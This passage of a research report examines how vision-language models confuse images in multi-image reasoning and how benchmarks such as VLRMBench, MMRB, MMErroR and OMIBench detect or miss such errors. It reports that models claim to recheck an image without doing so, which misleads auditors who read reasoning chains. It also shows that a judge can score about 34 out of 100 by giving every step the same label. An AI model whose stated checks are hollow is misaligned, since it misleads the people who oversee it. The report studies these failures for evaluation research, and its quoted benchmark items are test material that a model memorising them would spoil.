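In the first case, a developer could remove two-thirds of the reference errors and see no change in accuracy. On "which image" questions, the same improvement would add 16 points. Asking both kinds of question about the same images would therefore help reveal these errors. Here the model would score 90% on the first kind and 66% on "which image" questions. That gap would suggest reference errors but not prove them, since "which image" questions may be harder for other reasons.

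Models with very different rates of reference error can have the same accuracy. A model could score 81% if 10% of its chains had a reference error and all of those ended in a wrong answer, in which case no correct answer would hide an error. It could also score 81% if half of its chains had an error and 72% of those ended in a correct answer, in which case 44% of its correct answers would hide one.

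The figures for natural scenes in *Seeing Is Not Checking* can stand in for a and b. With a at 94.3%, b at 49.8% and r still assumed to be 30%, accuracy is again 81%, and 18% of the correct answers follow a false step. Measuring r requires scoring the steps. MMRB, a multi-image benchmark, scores them and reports a gap between its outcome and process scores.

### Swapping the picture while the model reasons

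Models often write that they are rechecking an image, with phrases such as "Wait, let me check the figure again." If they really looked again, they might catch a wrong reference before answering. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, using 15 open models from the Qwen, Kimi and ERNIE families.

The researchers made 800 pairs of similar pictures, mostly diagrams, charts and mathematics problems, in which a small change altered the correct answer. An angle might be 60° in one picture and 50° in the other. Five volunteers, each shown 50 pairs, found every relevant difference. The researchers had a model reason about one picture, then replaced it with the other, added a sentence in which the model said it would check the figure again, and let it continue. The model processed the new picture in full, so it had the information it needed to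 notice the change.

In a second version, the researchers ended the model's response and had a user ask it to check the image again. The table compares both versions with the accuracy of models that saw the second picture from the start:

| Model | Second picture from the start | After the model's own "let me check" | After a user's request to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
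| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The "Thinking" versions, which the developers trained to reason at length, were much worse at noticing the new picture on their own. But the larger one recovered completely when a user asked, so it could still read the picture. Shi and colleagues report drops of up to 60 points, but their baselines match the models' accuracy on the first picture. The table uses accuracy on the second picture as the baseline, which makes the drop for Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking about 50 points rather than 55.

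Several checks make it less likely that the result is an artefact. The two Thinking models in the table produced phrases like "wait" in 93% and 97% of their chains without any prompting, and they did just as badly when the image was swapped at one of those points. Even when the new image was unrelated to the old one, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking detected the swap only 35.6% of the time after its own "let me check", compared with 98.3% after a user's request. Accuracy also fell as the model kept more of its first reasoning chain.

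Too little attention to the image seems to be part of the cause. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%. Steering attention didn't help in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, but that study planted a false sentence instead of changing the image.

These tests involve one image at a time, so they bear only indirectly on cross-image reference errors. They show that "let me check Photo 2 again" is weak evidence that the model has checked Photo 2, but not how often a model that has confused Photos 1 and 2 would fail to correct itself. In normal use, the picture doesn't change, so a model that skips the check can still give the right answer and nobody will notice. The main test requires inserting text into the model's own response, which closed models don't allow, so Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash Preview only on the version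 with a user's request. It scored 86.1%, close to its normal 88.5%.

### Replacing the object in the question

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in an image, and kept those where the answer was yes. They then used Gemini 3 to replace the object with something unrelated while leaving the rest of the scene alone. They discarded failed edits, which left 117 images. The questions stayed the same, so the correct answer was now always no.

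Six open models said yes for 93% to 99% of the unedited images. After the edit, Qwen3-VL-4B still said yes for 27% of the 117 images, Qwen3-VL-32B for 35%, Gemma-3-12B for 50% and LLaVA-1.5-7B for 63%. The models weren't simply inclined to say yes, since they wrongly did so only 1% to 12% of the time on ordinary POPE images without the object, in a version of the test that also offered "unknown" as an answer. They seem to have inferred the missing object from the surrounding scene.

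Other edits gave similar results. When the researchers blacked out the object's exact outline, these models still answered yes 75% to 94% of the time, although the black shape may have revealed what the object was. Covering the whole rectangle around the object hid its shape and lowered the range to 44% to 84%.

This study also used single images, and it scored short answers rather than reasoning chains. Still, replacing an object could expose a mix-up between images that happens to produce a true statement. For example, a model might correctly state that Photo 1 has a kettle based only on Photo 2. If the kettle in Photo 1 is then replaced with a toaster, the model might produce the same statement, which would now be false.

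### Does it matter if the answer is right?

Someone who only wants to know how many mugs to pack can reasonably ignore the reasoning chain. Accuracy measures what they care about, as long as the test questions resemble their own. Step scores might even mislead them. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a chain can be faithful to the image and still end in a wrong conclusion, so the model with better steps may not give better answers.

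That defence fails once the questions change. A model with 90% accuracy on totals may score 66% on "which image" questions, as in the worked example, and the lower score can't be inferred from the higher one. Follow-up questions can expose the problem within a single conversation. A user who gets the right total may next ask which kitchen has the blue kettle, and the model's input now includes its earlier mistake.

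A wrong reference can also mislead people who read the reasoning steps, even when the final answer is correct. A doctor might ask how many lesions appear across two scans and get the right number, but also read in the steps that the larger lesion is in the later scan. If the model has swapped the scans, a shrinking lesion will look as if it is growing.

A written promise to re-examine an image could also give unwarranted reassurance to auditors, who read chains to decide how far to trust a model. Chains may leave out the steps that most need checking, and an auditor can't find a wrong reference in a comparison that the model never wrote down. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a benchmark that compares chains with reference steps, all 20 models had higher precision than recall, by factors of 1.2 to 5.3. The steps they wrote were often sound, but they skipped many that the benchmark expected.

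This matters most directly to developers who train models on chains, because they often keep only chains with a correct final answer. In the worked example, this filter would reduce the share of chains with a reference error from 30% to 22%, and the remaining errors would enter the training data as good examples. Rewarding only final answers raises a similar problem, which the section on training covers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also describes training sets sorted by final answer as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps. But it argues that models can learn useful patterns from chains that end wrongly, so a few faulty steps won't necessarily make the trained model worse. Determining how much harm wrong image references do in training would require more than the final answers in the data.

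## Planting errors in a chain and asking a model to find them

To test whether a model can detect wrong image references, researchers need chains with errors in known places. They can make these by changing some steps of a correct chain and recording which ones. A second model, the judge, then reads the altered chain and marks the steps it considers wrong. In the kitchen example, a researcher could swap "Photo 1" and "Photo 2" in the first two steps of the correct chain, and a good judge would mark both steps.

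A judge of this kind acts as a process reward model, which scores each step of a reasoning chain. Developers use such models to choose the best of several chains or to train other models, so a judge that overlooks swapped images may choose or reward chains that contain them. VLRMBench, which Ruan and colleagues released in early 2025, includes a task for this error.

### From 16,550 questions to 58

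Ruan and colleagues began with 16,550 questions and 19,343 images from eight existing datasets, four on mathematics, two on hallucination and two on multi-image understanding. They had a small model, Qwen2VL-7B, try to answer every question once without the images and once with them. They discarded the questions it answered correctly without the images, because those hardly tested vision, and the ones it answered correctly with the images, because those were too easy. That left 6,715 questions.

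A larger model, QVQ-72B-preview, wrote a reasoning chain for each of these, and the researchers kept only chains with a correct final answer. GPT-4o divided the chains into steps and did an initial check for errors, which left 3,335 chains. The researchers then removed very short and very long chains, and three PhD volunteers read the rest. If one of them found an error, all three reviewed the chain and corrected it. The final set has 1,000 chains.

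Chains that mix up images can pass a final-answer filter, so the volunteers were the main safeguard against them. If the volunteers missed a natural mix-up, the benchmark would count that step as correct, and a judge that flagged it would lose points.

Only 57 of the 1,000 chains come from the multi-image datasets (23 from BLINK and 34 from Mantis-Eval). The researchers turned the 1,000 chains into 12 tasks with 12,634 questions. In eight of the tasks, the judge receives an altered chain and labels each step 0 (no error) or 1 (error). The most general, "step correctness", has 998 chains with errors of any kind. The "image confusion" task has 58, one more than the number of multi-image chains. It is unclear where the extra item comes from, but another dataset may also have included a question with several images.

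### A plug, an outlet and two swapped images

The supplement to the paper contains one worked case of image confusion. The question is whether three images of a plug going into a power outlet are in the right order. They are, and the original chain explains why in five steps. The altered chain swaps the first two images:

| Step | Original chain | Altered chain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plug approaches the outlet in the first image, is partly inserted in the second and fully inserted in the third | Breaks off after "First image" | 0 |
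| 2 | This order makes sense: approach, partial insertion, full insertion | Puts the approach in the second image and the partial insertion in the first, then breaks off | 1 |
| 3 | Goes through all six possible orders and accepts only the original one | Breaks off after "Option 1" | 0 |
| 4 | Cites the curved cord in the second image and the nearby plug in the first | Puts the curved cord in the first image and the nearby plug in the second | 1 |
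| 5 | Yes, the images are in the correct order | Unchanged | 0 |

This index swap leaves the final answer correct, but the answer no longer follows from the steps. If the plug really were approaching in the second image and partly inserted in the first, the images would be out of order and the answer would be no. Step 5 is still labeled 0. In the printed instructions for several other tasks, a 1 means that the step was altered, and the same rule would explain the label here. Ruan and colleagues thus avoid the question, raised earlier, of how to label a conclusion, but a judge loses points for flagging a real inconsistency in step 5.

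The missing text looks like a processing fault. Steps 1, 2 and 3 each break off where the original had its first colon, while steps 4 and 5, which had no colons, are complete. The fault also changes what the case tests, because the lost part of step 1 described what each image showed. With that description, a judge could have found the swap by comparing steps 1 and 2, without looking at the images. There is still a clue in the wording, since the altered step 2 goes through the second image, then the first, then the third, in a chain where the order is described as correct.

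None of the seven judges in the supplement gave the right labels. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5VL-72B and InternVL2.5-38B flagged step 2 but missed the same swap in step 4. Qwen2.5VL-3B flagged all five steps. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Llama3.2-11B returned three labels for five steps, and QVQ-72B-preview answered the question about the plug instead of labeling the steps.

The case also fits the task's definition only loosely. Ruan and colleagues define image confusion as wrongly identifying an entity from one image as present in another, but the plug is present in all three images, and the altered chain moves only its state between images. A strict reading of the definition would also exclude some entity merges, such as treating the two kettles as one.

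### How the score works

Most steps in an altered chain are still sound, so a judge that never flags anything would have a high percentage of correct labels. Ruan and colleagues use a form of the F1 score instead. For the bad steps, F1 is

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a bad step that the judge flags, a false alarm is a sound step that it flags, and a miss is a bad step that it doesn't flag. The F1 for sound steps works the same way with the roles reversed. The benchmark combines the two:

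score = N_neg / (N_pos + N_neg) · F1_pos + N_pos / (N_pos + N_neg) · F1_neg

Here N_pos and N_neg are the numbers of sound and bad steps, and F1_pos and F1_neg are the corresponding F1 scores. The formula weights each F1 score by the other kind's share of the steps, so the rarer kind counts for more. The usual "weighted F1" in machine-learning software weights each class by its own share, so scores under the two formulas are not comparable.

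Suppose a chain has ten steps, two of them bad. A judge that finds one bad step and raises no false alarms has F1_neg = 2 / (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67 and F1_pos = 16 / (16 + 1 + 0) = 0.94. Its score is 0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.72. Other judges would score as follows:

| Judge's behaviour | F1, sound steps | F1, bad steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.89 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
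| Flags five steps, one of them bad | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Finds both bad steps, with two false alarms | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Finds one bad step, no false alarms | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Finds both bad steps, no false alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the usual weights, the judge that flags nothing would score 0.71.

Under this formula, a judge that flags every step scores 2p(1 − p) / (1 + p), where p is the share of bad steps. This score peaks at about 0.34, when about 41% of the steps are bad. A judge that flags nothing has the same maximum. A judge can therefore score up to about 34 out of 100 by giving every step the same label without reading the chain.

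In the plug case, the three judges that found one of the two swaps would each score 0.74, and Qwen2.5VL-3B, which flagged everything, would score 0.34. The formula doesn't cover lists of the wrong length, such as those from MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Llama3.2-11B.

### What the judges scored in early 2025

Ruan and colleagues tested 21 open models and five closed ones. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Judge | Step correctness | Image confusion | Difference |
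|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 65.7 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 64.6 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 72.8 | 63.3 | −9.5 |
| Ovis2-34B | 65.3 | 49.0 | −16.3 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 29.9 | 42.6 | +12.7 |
| Average of 11 open models below 10B | 37.4 | 28.4 | −9.0 |
| Average of 4 open models of 10B to 40B | 52.2 | 37.8 | −14.4 |
| Average of 6 open models above 40B | 53.8 | 38.0 | −15.8 |

Ruan and colleagues presented the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025, but all the judges date from early 2025 or earlier. No scores for newer judges on the image-confusion task seem to have appeared since.

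Fifteen of the 21 open models scored below 34 on image confusion, so their scores are no clear evidence that they could detect it. Even a model as large as Llama3.2-90B scored only 21.1. Some of these judges may have had trouble with the format rather than the images, as in the plug case. Qwen2VL-7B also scored 21.1, but it was at a particular disadvantage because the researchers had kept only questions it couldn't answer.

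The open models, apart from QVQ, could write at most 256 tokens per answer, while the closed models could write 4,096. A limit of 256 tokens is enough for a list of labels but leaves little room to reason first. This can't explain the whole gap between the open and closed models, because Qwen2.5VL-72B nearly matched GPT-4o under the lower limit.

With only 58 items, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. If the score were a simple percentage of independent items, a result near 65 would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. F1 isn't such a percentage, so this estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-4o or Qwen2.5VL-72B. The gap between those three and the average large open model is much harder to explain by chance.

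### Is image confusion harder to find than other errors?

Ruan and colleagues conclude from the 15.8-point drop among large open models that judges have little resilience to wrong image references. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for the drop to firmly support this conclusion.

Most of the step-correctness chains come from mathematics and concern a single image, so the drop may partly reflect the difficulty of judging several images, whatever the error. The planted errors also differ. For step correctness, the researchers instructed the model planting the errors to make the final answer wrong. In their example, a misreading of a pie chart affects six of the nine steps and leads to the wrong slice being identified as the largest, so the judge has six chances to detect a problem. In the plug case, the error affects two steps and does not change the answer.

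GPT-4o also did worse on longer chains, scoring 77.8 on step correctness for chains of up to ten steps and 68.6 for chains of more than 15. That difference is about as large as its drop on image confusion.

The existing data allow a fairer comparison. Step correctness covers 998 of the 1,000 chains, so at least 55 of the 57 multi-image chains must also have a version with an ordinary error. Comparing the judges' scores on both versions of the same chains would keep the images and questions constant.

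### What the judge knows in advance

However, the image-confusion prompt gives the judge two hints that the step-correctness prompt doesn't. It states that the chain contains at least one error, and it defines image confusion. In ordinary use, a judge doesn't know whether a chain has an error, let alone which kind, so the image-confusion scores could be too high. Two benchmarks from 2026 help estimate the effect of each hint.

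*MMErroR* bears on the first hint. Its 1,997 chains each contain one planted error, and the judge has to say which of the four types described earlier it belongs to. In one condition, the judge knows that there is an error. In the other, it can also answer "no error". The judges are much newer than those in VLRMBench:

| Judge | Knows there is an error | Doesn't know | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.65% | 61.39% | 5.3 |
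| GPT-5.2 | 64.30% | 58.54% | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.04% | 55.18% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 59.29% | 50.43% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 58.19% | 39.96% | 18.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.46% | 18.13% | 21.3 |

All 12 judges did worse without the hint, and some lost about half their score. Random choice among the four types gives about 23%, and human experts reached 76% to 90% when they knew there was an error. If image confusion behaves similarly, the best VLRMBench judges would lose a few points without the hint and weaker ones far more. Even without the hint, the test is easier than ordinary use because every chain in the set contains an error, so the scores don't reflect how often a judge would wrongly flag a sound chain.

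The second hint, the definition, seems to matter less. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRMBench-V, in which the judge normally receives a description of the error type and lists the faulty steps. The paper also repeated the test on 11 open models without the descriptions. InternVL-3-78B's overall accuracy fell by 8 percentage points, while InternVL-2.5-8B's rose by 5. On planted misreadings of the image, the error type closest to a wrong reference, five of the 11 models did better without the description, four did worse and two scored the same.

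Chan and colleagues gave two dedicated process reward models a different hint, the number of errors in each chain. These models score each step instead of listing the faulty ones, so the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring steps, as many as the chain had errors. Even with this hint, the better model, URSA-RM-8B, got only 16% of chains exactly right.

### What PRMBench-V and MMErroR leave out

Both newer benchmarks are far larger than the image-confusion task, but neither covers confusion between images.

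PRMBench-V has 907 questions from four datasets of mathematics and science problems. GPT-4o wrote a reasoning chain for each question. The researchers checked each chain by removing its last step and having three models finish it, and kept the chain only if all three reached the right answer. GPT-4o then planted each of nine types of error in a separate copy of each chain, producing 8,163 test cases. The types are redundant steps, circular logic, factual errors, contradictions between steps, misapplied domain rules, overconfidence, missing prerequisites, deceptive steps and visual misperception. The instructions for planting errors include only one image per problem, and none of the nine types is a reference to the wrong image.

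Visual misperception is the error type closest to a cross-image reference error, and the judges did poorly on it. Chan and colleagues count a chain as correctly judged only if the judge flags every bad step and no others. By this standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 30% of the chains with a planted misperception and GPT-4o on 20%. GPT-4o's precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.57, so the steps it flagged were usually bad, but it missed many other bad steps. In the plug case, it likewise found one swap but missed its repetition. All seven judges would have failed that case under the strict standard.

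*MMErroR* also uses single images, and its instructions for planting errors include two errors similar to an index swap. One is giving a region of the image the wrong label, which counts as a perception error. The other is answering about Bob when the question is about Alice, which counts as a comprehension error. If an actual index swap had come up, the reviewers would probably have discarded it, because they removed any chain whose error could plausibly belong to more than one type, as an index swap could.

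The missing category could matter in practice. In a further experiment, *MMErroR* gave models 200 questions, each with a faulty chain, and compared different kinds of help. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered correctly 82.5% of the time with the faulty chain alone, 84.0% when also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when told the type of error instead. GPT-5.2 showed nearly the same pattern, but Llama 4 Maverick gained little from either kind of help. A strong model might likewise recover better when told that two images were mixed up than when told which step was wrong, but a benchmark without that category can't test this.

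MMRB, the benchmark in *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), covers several images, but its chains are reference solutions that GPT-4o drafted and volunteers checked. Its test of reward models is a separate task.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planting errors lets the researcher know where each error is, produce rare errors in any number and compare judges on identical chains. There is also some evidence that skill at finding planted errors carries over to useful work. Chan and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B write 16 solutions to each question in MMK12, one of the datasets behind PRMBench-V, and asked seven judges to pick the best. Judges with higher PRMBench-V scores picked correct solutions more often, with a correlation of 0.86. On two benchmarks that PRMBench-V doesn't draw on, however, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.56, which are not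 statistically significant with so few judges.

The main worry is that a planted error leaves traces that a natural one would not. VLRMBench's printed instructions for its other tasks required steps without a planted error to stay exactly as they were. An altered step may then contradict its neighbours, and a judge can find it from the text alone. For example, a chain might first describe Photo 1 as the kitchen with the red kettle, and a planted error might later put the kettle in Photo 2. A model that had confused the two kitchens would more likely do so consistently, and the judge would have to check the photos to find the error. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o adjust the later steps to fit each planted error, which removes some of these clues but not contradictions with earlier steps.

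It is hard to tell how far this affects the image-confusion task. The supplement prints the instructions for planting errors in five of the eight step-based tasks, and image confusion isn't one of them. The one printed example swaps two images cleanly and in the same way in both steps. Natural confusion is often messier. In the leakage experiments described earlier, models sometimes blended two images instead, and a judge that can detect clean swaps may not detect a blend.

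Many planted errors also make bad test items. For *MMErroR*, GPT-5 planted errors in 10,000 chains, and 20 experts reviewed the results. In the first round they rejected 6,071 because the error was incoherent, ambiguous or of the wrong type. After two more rounds and a check of writing quality, only 1,997 remained. Ruan and colleagues describe a human review of the original chains but not of the altered ones, and the broken-off sentences in the plug case suggest that nobody corrected the altered chains. If a tenth of the 58 items were faulty, about six labels would be unreliable.

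The model that plants an error could also have an advantage as a judge, since it may recognise its own style. The paper on *MMErroR* lists this bias among its limitations. GPT-4o's scores on PRMBench-V show little sign of it. GPT-4o planted the errors in that benchmark but scored lower as a judge than two Gemini models.

A judge may share the weakness it is supposed to detect. To find the swap in the plug case, it has to connect "the first image" with the right picture, which the faulty chain fails to do. In *MMErroR*, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 87.0% of 200 original questions where it had diagnosed the planted error, and 71.5% of 200 where it had not. A question's difficulty could affect both diagnosis and answering, so the gap doesn't prove that one failure causes the other. One response is to give the judge separate evidence about the picture, as in *Grounding the Score* (2026), where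 a verifier checks the visual premises of each step.

Instead of planting errors, researchers can have people label the steps in existing solutions. VisualProcessBench has 26,950 human labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect in 2,866 solutions to mathematics and other academic problems. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), the best process reward model reached an overall F1 of 62.23 on this benchmark, compared with 59.79 for a standard one. The labels don't identify image confusion, so they can't show how many of the missed errors were wrong references.

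## Reference solutions and human labels of errors

Planting errors in reasoning chains tests whether a judge can find a known fault, but it doesn't show what goes wrong when models write chains unaided. Two benchmarks study these unaided chains. MMRB compares each chain with a reference solution, while OMIBench has experts read chains and name the cause of the error.

### How MMRB's reference solutions were made

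*Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* introduced MMRB in June 2025. The researchers collected 92 kinds of multi-image task from existing datasets, including MuirBench, MIRB and Mantis-Eval. The benchmark has 4,750 questions with an average of 6.17 images each.

GPT-4o received each question with its images and correct answer, and drafted three solutions. The solutions average 4.83 steps. GPT-4o had to assign every step to one of six types: task understanding, information grounding (taking facts from the images), commonsense seeking, logical reasoning, arithmetic calculating or drawing a conclusion. None of these types indicates which image a step is about. The three drafts were often alike, with an average of only 1.93 distinct solutions per question by the paper's count.

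Because GPT-4o had the answer, it could write plausible reasoning for it even when it had misread or confused the images. Seventeen annotators therefore compared the drafts with the images. They corrected at least one step in 1,198 of the 4,750 samples (about 25%) and fixed 355 wrong answers inherited from the source datasets. The paper doesn't classify the corrected steps by error type, so the number with wrong image references is unknown.

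The check took about 200 working hours. If that is the total for all 17 people, they averaged two and a half minutes per question, each with six images and up to three solutions. In that time, a person could notice an obvious mistake but could hardly check every statement against every image.

### A score for how much of the solution a model recovers

MMRB gives each model an outcome score, which is its final-answer accuracy, and a process score for its reasoning chain. Suppose a reference solution R has k steps, s₁ to sₖ, and the model's chain consists of the phrases p₁ to pₙ. The paper defines

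Precision(R) = (number of steps sᵢ that match at least one phrase pⱼ) / k

A match requires similar wording or a paraphrase, and the same type of step. The process score is the highest value the chain reaches on any of the question's reference solutions.

Despite its name, this measures recall. It divides by the number of steps in the reference solution, which gives the share of that solution that the model recovered. Precision would be the share of statements in the model's chain that are correct. A cross-image reference error is a false statement in that chain, so recall doesn't penalise it as long as the expected statements are also there.

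The kettle example shows the effect. Suppose the question is "How many mugs are there in total?" and the benchmark has two reference solutions. Solution A names the photos:

1. The task is to find the total number of mugs.
2. Photo 1 has two mugs.
3. Photo 2 has three mugs.
4. Photo 3 has one mug.
5. The total is six.

Solution B is vaguer:

1. The task is to find the total number of mugs.
2. Examine each photo and count its mugs.
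3. Add the counts to get six.

The next table assumes a strict judge that rejects a match when the photo number is wrong:

| Model's chain | Solution A | Solution B | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Swaps the mug counts of Photos 1 and 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Correct, but also compares a kettle in Photo 3 that doesn't exist | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
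| Gives only the answer, "six" | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The model loses credit for two steps under Solution A because of the swap, but it gets the higher of the two scores, so the vaguer solution decides the result. Having several solutions is meant to be fair to models that reason differently, but here it also removes the penalty for a wrong image reference. The invented comparison doesn't lower the score under either solution, because no reference step mentions a kettle.

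### What the judge can see

A text model, Qwen3-32B, does the matching. Its published prompt contains the reference solution and the evaluated model's chain, but not the images or the question. The judge must list the sentences that match each step and mark them as correct or incorrect. It can therefore detect a swap only if the reference step names the image and the judge treats the different number as a contradiction. The prompt has no instruction to check image numbers, and "Photo 1 has three mugs" differs from "Photo 2 has three mugs" by one character.

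The eight sample solutions in the paper vary widely in how they refer to images:

| Task | What the reference solution names |
|---|---|
| Count two-storey houses | Describes Image 1 and Image 2 separately |
| Relate two close-ups to a scene with a bear | Describes all three images by number |
| Find the missing picture in a recipe | Describes the first three images and the chosen one |
| Choose the next comic panel | Describes three panels in order, then "Image A" |
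| Solve a visual IQ test | Describes the puzzle and the chosen option |
| Find a matching face | Describes no face, and names only the first image and the chosen one |
| Find an overlapping map | Lists general map features and names only the chosen option |
| Find the diagram for a geometry problem | Names no image |

In the face task, the reference solution lists "facial features, hairstyle, clothing" as things to examine but doesn't include what any of the five people look like. A model could attribute the second person's hair to the fourth and still match every step. In the geometry task, the model has to pick the right diagram from eight, but the reference solution ends with the size of an angle and doesn't identify the correct diagram. A model that chose the wrong diagram could match that solution completely.

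Naming the images doesn't always help. In the comic task, "Image A" in the question refers to image 4. A judge that isn't given the question can't match the two names, so it might reject a correct statement about "image 4".

The recipe solution itself contains an ordering error. The question asks for the picture that comes just after the third image. The solution describes the third image as the finished dessert, but its reasoning requires the missing picture to come before the finished dessert. A model that put the missing picture in the right place would not match this step. The error remained after human review, and the researchers chose this solution as an example.

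### Process scores and final answers

The paper tested 34 models in this way. The table shows final-answer accuracy when the models reasoned step by step, along with their process scores:

| Model | Correct final answers | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.38% | 89.78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 65.98% | 85.76% |
| Grok 3 (thinking) | 47.16% | 84.41% |
| GPT-4o | 64.04% | 83.70% |
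| QVQ-72B-Preview | 51.47% | 82.38% |
| o1 | 73.36% | 79.31% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 56.66% | 65.87% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 54.50% | 5.77% |

The two Qwen models in the last rows answered about equally well, yet their process scores differ by 60 points. According to the paper, many small models don't write out their steps when asked, which leaves the judge with nothing to match. A low process score may therefore mean a short answer rather than bad reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show o1's full reasoning chain to users, which may partly explain why o1 has a lower process score than GPT-4o despite better answers.

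High process scores are hard to interpret too. Grok 3 recovered 84% of the reference steps but got more than half of the answers wrong. This is possible because the conclusion is only about one step in five. If a model with Grok 3's accuracy missed only the conclusions of the questions it got wrong, its process score would be about 89%. All eight sample solutions also begin with a step that restates the task, which a model can match without looking at the images.

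The overall scores are at least statistically stable, since 4,750 questions give a margin of error of about 1.4 points for a model that is right half the time. Scores for a single kind of task are much less precise, because each task has only about 50 questions, which gives a margin of about 14 points for such a model. That makes it hard to tell whether a model is especially weak on tasks that depend on image order. The paper argues that 18 questions per task are enough for a 95% confidence interval four points wide, and uses about 50 to be safe, but an interval that narrow takes about 2,400 questions when half of the answers are right.

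The researchers also sorted 282 responses from o1 by type of error. About a third involved incorrect reasoning, and another large group missed or misunderstood information in the images. About 15% failed to follow the instructions, and some annotators considered about 18% acceptable. Only a small number failed to recognise the order of the images.

This is weak evidence that o1 rarely confused images. "Image order" is a narrow category, and an annotator could easily have labeled a swapped description as misunderstood image information. The annotators also could judge only from o1's visible answers.

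### Choosing between a draft and its correction

The human corrections gave the researchers material for a second test. They built 2,313 pairs, each with a faulty GPT-4o solution and its corrected version, and asked eight models to pick the better one. Each model judged the pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. The averages in the last column are calculated from the two published scores:

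| Judge | First test set | Order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward-8B | 29.58% | 80.20% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.69% | 10.20% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.29% | 46.56% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 54.02% | 30.01% | 42.0% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 32.43% | 46.70% | 39.6% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward-7B | 39.04% | 39.04% | 39.0% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward-7B | 38.00% | 38.00% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.51% | 19.34% | 32.4% |

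GPT-4o-mini seems to have chosen between solutions mostly by their position. The published prompts put the corrected solution first. If the first test set always did so, GPT-4o-mini picked the first solution 86% of the time when it was the corrected one and 90% of the time when it was the faulty one. If only the corrected-first order had been tested, its 85.69% would look like a strong result.

Random guessing would average 50%, and only R1-Reward did better. The Skywork and IXC models, which rate each solution separately and so aren't affected by order, scored the faulty version higher about 61% of the time. GPT-4o's very low average might reflect a preference for its own drafts, but that wouldn't explain the Skywork and IXC results. Perhaps the human edits made the text less fluent, and the judges rewarded fluency.

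None of these judges reliably preferred the corrected multi-image solution in this test. The pairs contain all kinds of errors, so the test doesn't measure how well the judges detect wrong image references in particular. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### OMIBench: asking experts for the cause

OMIBench, which Chen and colleagues released in April 2026, has 1,322 Olympiad problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with an average of 3.07 images each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted up to 16 reference solutions for each problem, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. Annotators with experience in such competitions then corrected or rewrote them. Their guidelines list checks on concepts, calculations, completeness, consistency with the final answer, and clarity, but none specifically covers whether each step refers to the right image.

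The benchmark's main measure, GPTScore, is stricter than final-answer accuracy. A language model compares each response with the official answer and rejects the response if its conclusion is wrong or its reasoning has clear logical errors. The two measures differ greatly for weak models such as InternVL3.5-1B, which scored 21.56% on exact-match accuracy but 8.62% on GPTScore. Chen and colleagues examined cases where the measures disagreed and found that weak models often chose the right option after flawed reasoning.

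GPTScore, however, has the same limitation as MMRB's process score. Chen and colleagues describe the judge as a text-based model, and its prompt includes the official answer but no reference steps. The judge can detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, but it can't detect that a consistent chain of reasoning has swapped two photos.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest GPTScore, 50.53%, and an exact-match accuracy of 42.79%. The version of the paper published in July 2026 gives the same top score, and there seem to be no results for newer models. Because the score is for a 2025 model, it may not be the current limit. On a subset of 52 problems, the same model got 48% right, compared with 81% and 83% for two human experts and 58% and 62% for two trained non-experts.

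To find out why models fail, the researchers had experts read 100 randomly chosen responses step by step. The experts looked for the first fatal error in each response and assigned it exactly one cause: visual perception, cross-image association, logical reasoning, misunderstood instructions or "other". The guidelines define a cross-image association error as one in which the model "fails to synthesize or track information across multiple images". Their examples include misunderstanding a sequence in time, failing to match an object between views and combining data from separate panels incorrectly.

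This category is broader than cross-image reference error. A model that reads three charts correctly but uses only two has failed to combine the images, although it hasn't confused them. The category may also be too narrow, because a longer definition in the appendix requires the model's descriptions of the individual images to be largely accurate. As described earlier, an index swap can look like a misreading, and an annotator who takes it for one would therefore label it a perception error.

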